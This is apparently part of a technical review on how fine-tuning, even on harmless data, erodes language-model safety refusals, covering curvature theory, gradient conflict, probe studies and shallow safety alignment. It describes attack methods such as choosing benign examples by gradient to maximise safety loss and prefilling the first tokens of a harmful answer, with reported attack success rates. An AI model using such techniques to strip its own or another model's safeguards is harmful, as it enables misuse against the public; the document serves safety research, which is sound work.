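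Learning the new task didn't require repurposing the safety weights, at least in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, who suggest that training created new routes around the old mechanism. Frozen weights can also stop matching their inputs if training changes the layers before them.

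## How small updates can damage safety

Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can undo a model's refusals. This is surprising if only a few directions in weight space matter for safety, because an update in a random direction would almost entirely miss them. Suppose safety depends on d = 100 directions in a model with n = 8 billion weights. The squared length of a random update divides equally, on average, among any n directions at right angles, so the 100 safety directions get a share of d/n, or about 1.25 × 10⁻⁸. An update of length 1 would move the model by only about 0.0001 within those directions.

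Real updates aren't random, so they may damage safety by pointing towards the safety directions from the start. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that even an update that begins at right angles to the safety directions can curve into them.

### The cost of a small movement

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log probability that a model gives to ideal answers on a set of safety prompts. If the aligned weights are the best possible ones for those prompts, the slope there is zero, so a small change Δθ does damage only through curvature:

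damage ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ

We take a safety prompt, sample an answer from the model and compute q, the gradient of that answer's log probability with respect to the weights. The Fisher information matrix F is the average of qqᵀ over many prompts and answers. A small update Δθ changes an answer's log probability by about q · Δθ, so ΔθᵀFΔθ is about the average square of that change. An update is damaging by this measure if it greatly changes how likely the model is to give its present answers.

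Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. Moving the weights by 0.01 along a direction of curvature 100 lowers the typical probability of an ideal answer by about 0.5%, since ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005. Moving them by 0.1 along a direction of curvature 1 lowers it by the same amount.

If the 100 safety directions all have curvature 100 and the rest have none, an update of length 0.1 that lies entirely within the safety directions raises the safety loss by 0.5. A random update of the same length raises it 80 million times less on average.

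This damage differs from harmful compliance, because a model that words its refusals differently gives the ideal answers a lower probability without becoming less safe.

### How an update can curve towards safety

The argument rests on three conditions. Low-rank sensitivity means nearly all the curvature of F lies in a few directions. Initial orthogonality means g, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, has almost no component in those directions at the start. Curvature coupling means g gains such a component as the weights change.

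Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, which describes how g changes as the weights move. Early in training, the weights have moved by about

−tg + ½t²Hg

The first term misses the sensitive directions, but the second may not.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Let a be a weight that the new task needs and b one that affects safety, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be −a + ab. At the start, changing b has no effect on this loss, so the gradient points only along a. Once a has grown, however, lowering b reduces the loss too. Gradient descent therefore gives a ≈ t and b ≈ −t²/2. If safety has a curvature of 100 along b, the damage is

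½ × 100 × (t²/2)² = 12.5t⁴

This is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, or 16 times as much.

Springer and colleagues generalise this to a lower bound of about γ²t⁴/8, where t is the early training time. γ is the length of the part of Hg in the sensitive directions, after multiplying each component by the square root of the curvature in its direction. In the example, γ is 10. Doubling t multiplies the bound by 16, whatever the value of γ.

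They use this law to explain why safety can seem to fail suddenly. But t⁴ grows very slowly at first, while damage from any direct overlap between the gradient and the sensitive directions grows with t². If the gradient in the example had started with a component of just 0.1 along b, that component alone would have caused damage of 0.005 by t = 0.1, four times as much as the curved drift. A collapse within the first few steps therefore suggests direct overlap. Such overlap is plausible in real models, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour.

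### What the bound assumes

The derivation assumes that the aligned model's answers to the safety prompts follow the ideal distribution exactly, which no real model achieves. If some slope remains, damage also has a part proportional to t. That part can be negative, in which case fine-tuning would at first make the model safer. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues replace this assumption with a weaker one, that the damage is at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ minus a small error. Even the weaker assumption can hold only where the slope is zero.

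The derivation also treats training as smooth, continuous gradient descent, whereas developers usually train in separate steps on small batches with an optimiser such as Adam. The proof has a gap too, because it leaves an error term proportional to t³. This term is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so it could cancel the bound in the period the law describes. The two-weight example avoids this problem only because its damage is exactly quadratic in b.

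Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable when their conditions hold, but they didn't measure γ, which takes a lot of computation in a large model. We therefore don't know whether real fine-tuning meets the third condition. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, dispute that fine-tuning must harm safety. They lowered the rate of unsafe answers, initially 16%, by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps. They blame poor training choices for much of the damage that others attribute to an inherent trade-off.

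### Testing the geometry

Springer and colleagues checked for low-rank sensitivity by estimating F separately for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers. They first compressed the gradients to 4,096 dimensions with a random projection. The eigenvalues fell steeply, as the theory requires. But a matrix built from 100 answers can have curvature in at most 100 directions, so the test could not have shown a rank above 100. The steep fall within those 100 directions is better evidence, though Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a similar but less steep fall for science questions.

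Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and had a third model rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
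| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Each fine-tune also has an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, computed from the compressed weight change. After full fine-tuning, the score was high for the harmful data and the two kinds of bad advice, and much lower for the summaries, the maths and the random Alpaca examples.

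The overlap score worked less well for the cases that are hardest to explain, where harmless-looking data damages safety. The Alpaca examples chosen by gradient look harmless but did great damage in both models after full fine-tuning, and their score did not clearly set them apart from the benign datasets. In Qwen, the maths problems did nearly as much damage as bad medical advice despite their lower overlap. Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Two of the LoRA runs also left Llama as safe as before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the damage is inevitable.

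The score measures only the weights' final position, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether they curved into the sensitive directions or moved along them from the start.

### Measuring conflict between gradients

A more direct test compares the gradient of the new task's loss with the gradient of a safety loss by computing their cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A negative cosine means the two gradients conflict.

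In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this cosine for training data with different shares of harmful examples. It was 0.02 when all the data was harmless and fell steadily as the harmful share rose, reaching −0.16 when all the data was harmful. They concluded that harmless data causes no conflict, and designed a training method that removes the opposing part of the gradient when conflict appears.

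When the cosine is near zero, a very small step from the current weights hardly changes the safety loss on average, but safety may still not survive a whole fine-tune. The cosine was only −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, yet in Yi and colleagues' main experiment, the model gave unsafe answers to 54% of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning on such a mixture.

The cosine also changes during training. In the two-weight example, the safety gradient is zero at the start, so the cosine is undefined. By t = 0.1, the cosine is about −0.1. A cosine that stayed near 0.02 throughout training would be evidence against strong curvature coupling, but a single measurement at the start would not.

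Averages can also hide conflict, because a cosine of 0.5 in one half of a network can offset a cosine of −0.5 in the other. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences among attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They scored each head by how far its safety and task gradients opposed each other and by how much ordinary abilities depended on it. They gave a Qwen model safety training in only a quarter of its heads. Its average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 76.9 to 54.8 when they trained the heads with the most conflict, and to 73.3 when they trained those with the least. Safety improved slightly more when they trained the heads with the least conflict. The experiment shows that conflict between safety training and other abilities can be local, but it does not show that local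 conflict causes refusals to fail.

Individual training examples also differ in how much they damage safety. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues chose 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Attacks on a model trained on these examples succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% for a model trained on 100 random ones. Reddy and colleagues applied the idea to Tulu 3, an open instruction dataset with 939,343 examples. When they removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, the success rate of an automated attack fell by up to 22%.

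These differences may help reconcile Yi and colleagues' result with that of *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which found that safety gradients occupy few directions, while task gradients occupy many, and that the two are "often negatively correlated". The gradients can conflict in particular directions even if their averages do not.

If conflict were the main cause of the damage, training on the least conflicting examples would be safe. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on two versions with extra safety training. They ranked Alpaca examples with two published methods, then fine-tuned each model on the 100 examples with the least conflict. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

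| Model | Before | 100 random examples | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflict usually reduced the damage but never came close to preventing it. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss is but isn't necessary for it. That conclusion is weakened because the 100 lowest-conflict examples in Alpaca may still conflict somewhat, and the gradients could have changed over five passes of full fine-tuning. The training method also mattered a great deal. After Guo and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the original chat model on 100 Alpaca examples, it gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of harmful requests.

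### Conflicting answers to the same prompts

Some trade-offs would remain even if training could find the best possible weights. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse a developer who minimises the task loss plus λ times the loss on a set of safety data. They prove that the resulting shortfall on the task is at most

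λ Σ D(x) KL(x)

The sum covers only prompts x that can occur in both datasets. D(x) is how often x occurs in the safety data, and KL(x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two datasets' answers to x differ.

Suppose a prompt makes up 1% of the safety data. It is paired with a refusal 90% of the time in the safety data and 10% of the time in the task data, so the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. With λ = 0.5, this prompt adds at most 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.76 ≈ 0.009 to the task loss. If the datasets share no prompts, the limit on the added loss is zero and the model can learn the task perfectly. A benign dataset contains no harmful requests, so by this result, learning it need not compete with learning refusals.

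The safety shortfall has its own upper limit, which shrinks as λ grows and as the developer's safety data becomes more like the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses no safety data, so λ = 0 and the limit is infinite. The theorem therefore gives no limit on the damage from ordinary fine-tuning and no estimate of its size.

Chen and colleagues also consider a developer who keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model. The extra safety loss is then at most Lε, where L is the steepest average slope between the aligned model and any point in that region. This gives an upper limit on the damage, while the t⁴ law gives a lower limit.

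Their experiments with Llama-2-7B are consistent with overlap playing a role. The task shortfall was smallest after fine-tuning on code edits, which have little in common with the alignment data, and larger after fine-tuning on Alpaca, which has similar prompts. But the alignment data was Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, so the experiments measured how well the model kept imitating those answers and did not test refusals.

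The theorem also counts only identical prompts as overlap. A real network generalises, so training on harmless prompts may change its answers to harmful ones that look similar.

### Rebound after safety training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, include generalisation between prompts in their account. They follow the probability p that a model gives an aligned answer, such as a refusal. In their analysis, a small training step changes p in proportion to

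p(1 − p) × (rebound + driving force)

Each training step on the new data makes the answers in that data more likely (the driving force) and the model's current outputs less likely (the rebound). How far both effects carry over to harmful requests depends on a kernel, which measures how strongly a step on one prompt affects the output for another.

In the simplest case, the kernel treats all prompts alike, and refusals and compliant answers share no opening words. The rebound on the first word is then −pA + (1 − p)C, where A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the opening words among refusals, and C is the same sum among compliant answers. Suppose p is 0.9 and compliant answers have ten equally likely opening words, so C is 0.1. If every refusal starts with "Sorry", A is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If refusals have five equally likely opening words, A is 0.2 and the rebound is −0.17.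 A model should therefore lose its refusals more easily when they tend to start with the same word.

The name "rebound" is a little misleading because it suggests a pull that acts by itself. If the new data exactly matched the model's current outputs, the driving force would cancel the rebound and p would not change.

To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues gave base models safety training with four sets of refusals, ranging from a single fixed template to a wide variety of styles. They then trained the models on harmful answers or on Alpaca. Either way, models with more uniform refusals lost safety faster, even when the models being compared started with equal safety rates. This fits the theory, but it could also be because varied refusals teach a more general rule. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size. Their derivation also assumes that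 the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, an assumption that may fail in longer training.

### Whether spare capacity would help

All of these mechanisms can operate in a network with spare capacity. Chen and colleagues assume that the model can represent both the safety answers and the task answers. The trade-off they describe therefore comes entirely from contradictory answers to shared prompts, and a larger model would face it too. The rebound occurs in a network of any size, because raising the probability of one answer must lower the probability of others.

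The curved drift doesn't depend on a shortage of capacity either. In the two-weight example, the model could keep improving at the task by raising *a* while *b* stayed at zero. It loses safety because lowering *b* reduces the task loss a little further, and that loss includes no penalty for lowering it. Adding a penalty on changes to *b* would preserve safety with slightly worse task performance and no additional weights.

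Capacity could still affect how much damage these mechanisms do. If features overlap more in a narrow network, that network might have a larger γ, or a kernel that links harmless prompts more strongly to harmful ones. Researchers could test this by giving models of several widths the same safety training and fine-tuning, then estimating γ in each. If wider models had a smaller γ and their refusals lasted longer, limited capacity would be part of the cause.

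## What is lost when refusal weakens

A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but act on the difference less often. The refusal rate can be the same in both cases, but only the first would suggest that new material had displaced safety training because the network had no spare capacity.

### Reading harmfulness with a frozen probe

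Cao and colleagues looked for the distinction in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained every model with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using three random seeds per dataset. They also fully fine-tuned two of the models on three of the datasets. Each run used 1,600 examples.

Cao and colleagues used linear probes, like those in the toy networks, trained to give harmful requests a high score and harmless ones a low score. They fitted the probes on the original chat models, using 432 requests of each kind, and tested them on 288 others of each kind. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models. These probes work only if the distinction between harmful and harmless requests is still in the same direction, whereas a new probe fitted on each fine-tuned model might have found it even if fine-tuning had moved it to a direction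 that the rest of the network doesn't use.

They read the activations at two tokens. One is the last token of the user's request, where the model has processed everything the user wrote. The other is the last of the few template tokens that chat software adds after each request to mark the start of the model's turn. There, the model computes the first token of its answer.

The measure of separation is

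d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / spread

where the spread is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. Retention is d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by d′ in the original. A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the two groups as well as before, and 0.5 means the gap has halved relative to the spread.

### Intact at the request, weaker before the answer

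At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In the models with weaker refusals, the activations typically shifted by about half the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request, but the two groups stayed as far apart as before along the probe's direction.

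At the end of the template, however, median retention was 0.38 in the 84 fine-tunes that raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points, compared with 0.87 in the other 54. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between retention there and the rise in compliance was −0.87, where −1 would mean that a larger rise always went with lower retention.

The gap shrank because harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. The harmful requests that a model went on to carry out moved the most. After training on Alpaca, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied a list of tools for scraping email addresses. On a scale where the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, fine-tuning raised the score of the request for this list from 0.84 to 0.90 at the request's last token, but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.01 at the end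 of the template.

The table gives median retention for several versions of the test. "Weakened" refers to fine-tunes that raised compliance by at least 10 points and "kept" to the rest.

| Probe | End of request: weakened | End of request: kept | End of template: weakened | End of template: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe fitted again on each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
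| Frozen non-linear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen linear probe, requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for the length of a request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Refitting the probe recovers part of the loss at the end of the template, so some of the loss comes from a misaligned readout, as in the toy networks. The rest is a real decline in linear separation. The length probe in the last row, which is unrelated to harm, also got worse at this token, so fine-tuning disturbs the token in general. But the length probe's decline followed the loss of refusals much less closely.

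The row for new sources qualifies the result at the request. The harmful and harmless requests in the main test came from different collections, so a probe could tell them apart partly by style. On requests from unfamiliar collections, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and fine-tuning somewhat reduced the separation at the request. Separation still fell much more at the end of the template.

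These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that new material displaces safety training when a network runs out of capacity. After fine-tuning, the models still represented a request as harmful, in the same place and in nearly the same form, but the link between that information and the answer had changed. Competition for capacity could still contribute at the end of the template, where one activation has to carry everything the model needs to begin its answer. The probes also test only a coarse distinction, so a model could have lost finer knowledge about harm without changing the probe results.

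### The type of data matters

The LoRA runs also show that the amount of new training doesn't determine how much refusal weakens. For any one model, the number of examples and the number of trained weights were the same for every dataset. The table covers seven of the eight models, each trained three times on each dataset.

| Dataset | Content | Runs that weakened refusal | Median change in harmful compliance |
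|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | +22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | +22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 | +15 points |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3 of 21 | 0 points |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | −1 point |

The eighth model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, showed the same split. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused after GSM8K training, but after Alpaca training it began its answer with "Plan the heist".

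If a shortage of capacity were the cause, training on mathematics should have weakened refusal too, unless mathematics takes up much less capacity than general instructions. A more plausible explanation is that harmful requests resemble the training examples in Alpaca and Dolly, which pair many kinds of everyday requests with direct answers. Exam questions look quite different. Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and mathematics did sometimes weaken refusal. All three GSM8K runs that did so used OLMo-2-13B, where harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Springer and colleagues also saw heavy damage from 100 mathematics problems in a small Qwen model.

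Among the LoRA runs in OLMo, those trained on GSM8K had the lowest retention at the end of the template, between 0.20 and 0.23. The drift therefore accompanies the loss of refusals, whichever dataset causes it. Harmful compliance also varied with the random seed, by up to 26 points between runs with the same model and data.

### What a surviving signal proves

A probe can decode information from a model's activations that no later layer uses. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token.

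Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in the activations of chat models. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's internal judgement of harm. Training models to accept harmful instructions hardly affected that judgement. This is causal evidence that the harmfulness signal influences the original chat models, but it is less clear how much a fine-tuned model still relies on it.

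The probe at the end of the template seems to measure something close to the model's inclination to refuse. In the original models, it flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models often refuse, while the probe at the end of the request flagged at most 6% of them. If the template probe does measure that inclination, its strong correlation with harmful compliance is less surprising and does little to explain why the inclination fell. The timing of the drift is consistent with a causal role but doesn't prove one. In the LoRA runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step and that ended with weaker refusals, most of the drift was complete after 25 of the 200 steps, when compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

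It also matters when the model acquired the signal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He et al., 2026) compared 18 pretrained models with their chat versions. Harmful and harmless requests were already separable in the pretrained models, and later training didn't systematically improve the separation, but it did strengthen the push towards refusal. Weng and colleagues measured this push by converting activations into scores for vocabulary tokens and comparing tokens typical of refusals with those typical of compliance, before and after each part of a layer. For harmful requests, the push from the feed-forward layers was stronger in all 18 chat models than in their pretrained versions. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the positive push before the later training and 64% after it.

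A test for a harmfulness signal at the end of the request would probably find one even in a pretrained model that has never learned to refuse. If the signal survives fine-tuning, that shows something from pretraining is still in place, but the model may have lost what safety training added, which is mostly the step from recognizing harm to refusing.

Guo and colleagues examined the step towards refusal in a Llama model with extra safety training, before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. They copied activations from the safe version into the fine-tuned one at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal tokens. This result was almost guaranteed, because that activation nearly determines the next token. Their readings from the intermediate layers are more informative. In the fine-tuned model, support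 for refusal tokens still grew through the middle and late layers, but support for compliance tokens grew earlier and ended higher. At least part of the step towards refusal had therefore survived, but the support for compliance outweighed it.

### Suppressed or erased

If fine-tuning only suppresses refusals, a little training should bring them back. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%, then rose to about 99% after training on ten refusals. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that training on a single safety example can restore safety. In one model, the success rate of attacks rose from 1.5% to 98.5% after training on 500 harmful examples, then fell to 0% after training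 on the safety example.

Guo and colleagues found the same after benign fine-tuning. Ten safety examples reversed the damage from 100 ordinary ones, and 50 reversed the damage from 5,000. They also restored some refusals without further training, by starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This reduced the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

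Refusing may simply be easy to learn, so quick recovery is weaker evidence than it seems that safety training survived. A fairer test would give the same ten examples to a pretrained model without safety training. If that model learned to refuse just as fast, the recovery wouldn't show that anything had survived. An opening apology could also make a model decline whatever the user asked, so tests that use one need a control with harmless requests.

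Factual knowledge allows a cleaner test, because a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Even the copy from the end of the new training scored 96%, so the model had kept almost all the facts and lost the habit of answering in the required way.

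Similar results exist for other abilities. Kotha and colleagues found in 2024 that a different prompt can restore capabilities that fine-tuning seems to have removed. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, taught a model to reason through mathematics problems by training it repeatedly on a few hundred solutions. Twenty further updates on everyday instructions, at a high learning rate, cut its accuracy from 95% to 59%. Five updates of reasoning training then closed 98% of the gap between it and a more robust model. Examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics worked as well, although they took 20 updates.

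The model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before Sheikh trained it. When Sheikh taught it multiplication in base 7, which was new to it, the same later training on instructions erased the skill. Recognising harm resembles the mathematics the model already knew, because models learn it in pretraining, but they learn to refuse later, so refusal may be more like the base 7 multiplication.

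Suppression and erasure can also happen together. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, modelled each fact as a key (such as a person's name) that leads to an answer. Each key is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is specific to one fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. Learning a new fact moves the representation of an old one in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is about α because the specific parts are nearly at right angles. If the new answers are all of one kind, the new facts push in a similar direction. All the old representations then shift together towards the new answers, which hides the old facts but preserves the differences between them. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and do lasting damage.

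Palit and colleagues found both effects in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. After training it on new facts, they removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This brought back most of the old facts the model had stopped recalling. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A slow loss of individual facts remained.

Refusals don't fit the simplest version of this account. Cao and colleagues found that only harmful requests drifted at the end of the template, whereas a shift common to all requests would have left harmful and harmless ones as far apart as before. Longer fine-tuning can also do damage that a few safety examples don't repair. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, one of Guo and colleagues' models fell from 63% to 28% on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. Fifty safety examples restored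 its refusals but raised that score by only half a percentage point.

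## Why refusals may be easier to overwrite than other behaviour

Refusals may fade easily because of how developers teach them. Safety data often pairs very different harmful requests with nearly the same short answer. The training mainly changes the first few words of the model's answers, and it uses far less text than pretraining. Researchers have proposed each of these three facts as an explanation, and a fourth explanation is based on how closely the safety data resembles what the model learns next. All four explanations could apply even to a network with spare capacity.

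### Refusals that all sound alike

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the answers. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers to ordinary instructions but over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

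They suggest that a model learns a fixed refusal as an isolated special case, a sentence that the pretrained model is unlikely to produce and that hardly depends on the request. If so, learning to refuse should resemble learning any other fixed sentence. In their training runs, models learned a fixed refusal and a fixed unrelated sentence equally fast, reproducing either almost perfectly within about 100 steps. They then computed the gradient that each kind of answer produces in the output layer, using one model and one batch of four harmful requests.

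| Answer in the training data | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine with the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural answer to each request | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

The gradient norms give little information beyond the losses, because a token's gradient in this layer grows as the probability the model assigns to that token falls. Repetition also raises the norm, since four copies of one sentence all raise the probability of the same tokens, while the gradients from four different answers partly cancel out. A large gradient while a model learns to refuse doesn't show that later training will erase the refusal. That needs a separate test.

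For that test, Zhang and colleagues produced natural safety answers by telling Llama and Qwen chat models to analyse why each request was harmful and respond accordingly. They first weakened these models' refusals. Without that step, 94% of the Llama model's answers still began with a standard refusal. They then trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, followed by 10,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The last column of the table is the share of safe answers after the Alpaca training divided by the share before it.

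| Model | Safety answers | Harmful before Alpaca | Harmful after Alpaca | Safety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49% | 75% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat model's usual answers | 47% | 64% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural answers | 29% | 59% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 24% | 87% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat model's usual answers | 18% | 73% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural answers | 11% | 70% | 33% |
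| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 42% | 80% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | Chat model's usual answers | 38% | 69% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural answers | 35% | 61% | 61% |

Models trained on natural answers ended up the safest, but none stayed safe. After the Alpaca training, Mistral gave harmful answers to 70% of requests if it had first been trained on natural answers and 87% if it had been trained on fixed refusals, but 13 points of that gap existed before the Alpaca training. Every model lost the largest share of its safety when it had been trained on fixed refusals. However, safety from training on the chat model's usual answers lasted as well as safety from natural answers in Mistral, and better in Qwen, so much of the gain in durability may come from not repeating a few stock sentences.

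Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates durability from initial safety more cleanly. They sampled 50 answers to each request from one model and used preference training to favour a safe one. When they favoured the model's most probable safe answer, the harmful rate rose from 15% to 59% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. When they favoured its least probable safe answer, the rate rose from 13% to 66%. The model trained on improbable answers started slightly safer but ended less safe. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of an answer's probability, its length and its connection to the request.

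### Safety in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training takes a shortcut. A pretrained model is already unlikely to give instructions after the words "I apologize, but I cannot". When the researchers started the pretrained Llama-2-7B's answers with those words, the share that were harmful fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety training therefore only has to make such an opening likely.

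To see whether it does more than that, they took harmful requests x with harmful answers y and compared the chat model with its pretrained version at each position k:

Dₖ = KL(chat model's next token ‖ pretrained model's next token), given x and the first k − 1 tokens of y

The chat model's predictions differed greatly from the pretrained model's for the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but much less afterwards. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 42% of the time.

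This could also partly explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety training. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces very large gradients on the first tokens, where refusals begin. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, but had reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

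If the early steps do the damage, making them gentler should prevent it. In another set of runs, the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps, a common technique called warm-up. This cut harmful answers after training on SAMSum from 23.4% to 3.8%. The model learned the same material and summarised just as well in both cases, so storing that material did not require the loss of safety. Warm-up gave no protection when the training data consisted of harmful answers.

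The researchers also tried to make the safety training deeper, so that the model would refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They trained the chat model on 256 harmful requests, and half the time the example answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before switching to a refusal. Training it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers preserved its other behaviour.

| Test | Original model: harmful | Deepened model: harmful |
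|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| After training on SAMSum | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| After training on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| After training on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The deepened model retained its refusals much better than the original after training on harmless data. But it had also received more safety training, and no comparison model received the same extra training on ordinary refusals, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training alone.

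Researchers disagree about whether shallow safety is inevitable. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that token-by-token training causes it by giving early tokens larger gradients, whatever the safety method. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues more specifically that once a refusal has begun, the model already predicts the rest, so it learns little from the later tokens.

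Some newer methods affect tokens further into the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), teaching safety in stages made preference training suppress unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that the trained model still differs greatly from the starting model deep into the response. Whether safety training stays shallow therefore seems to depend at least partly on the method.

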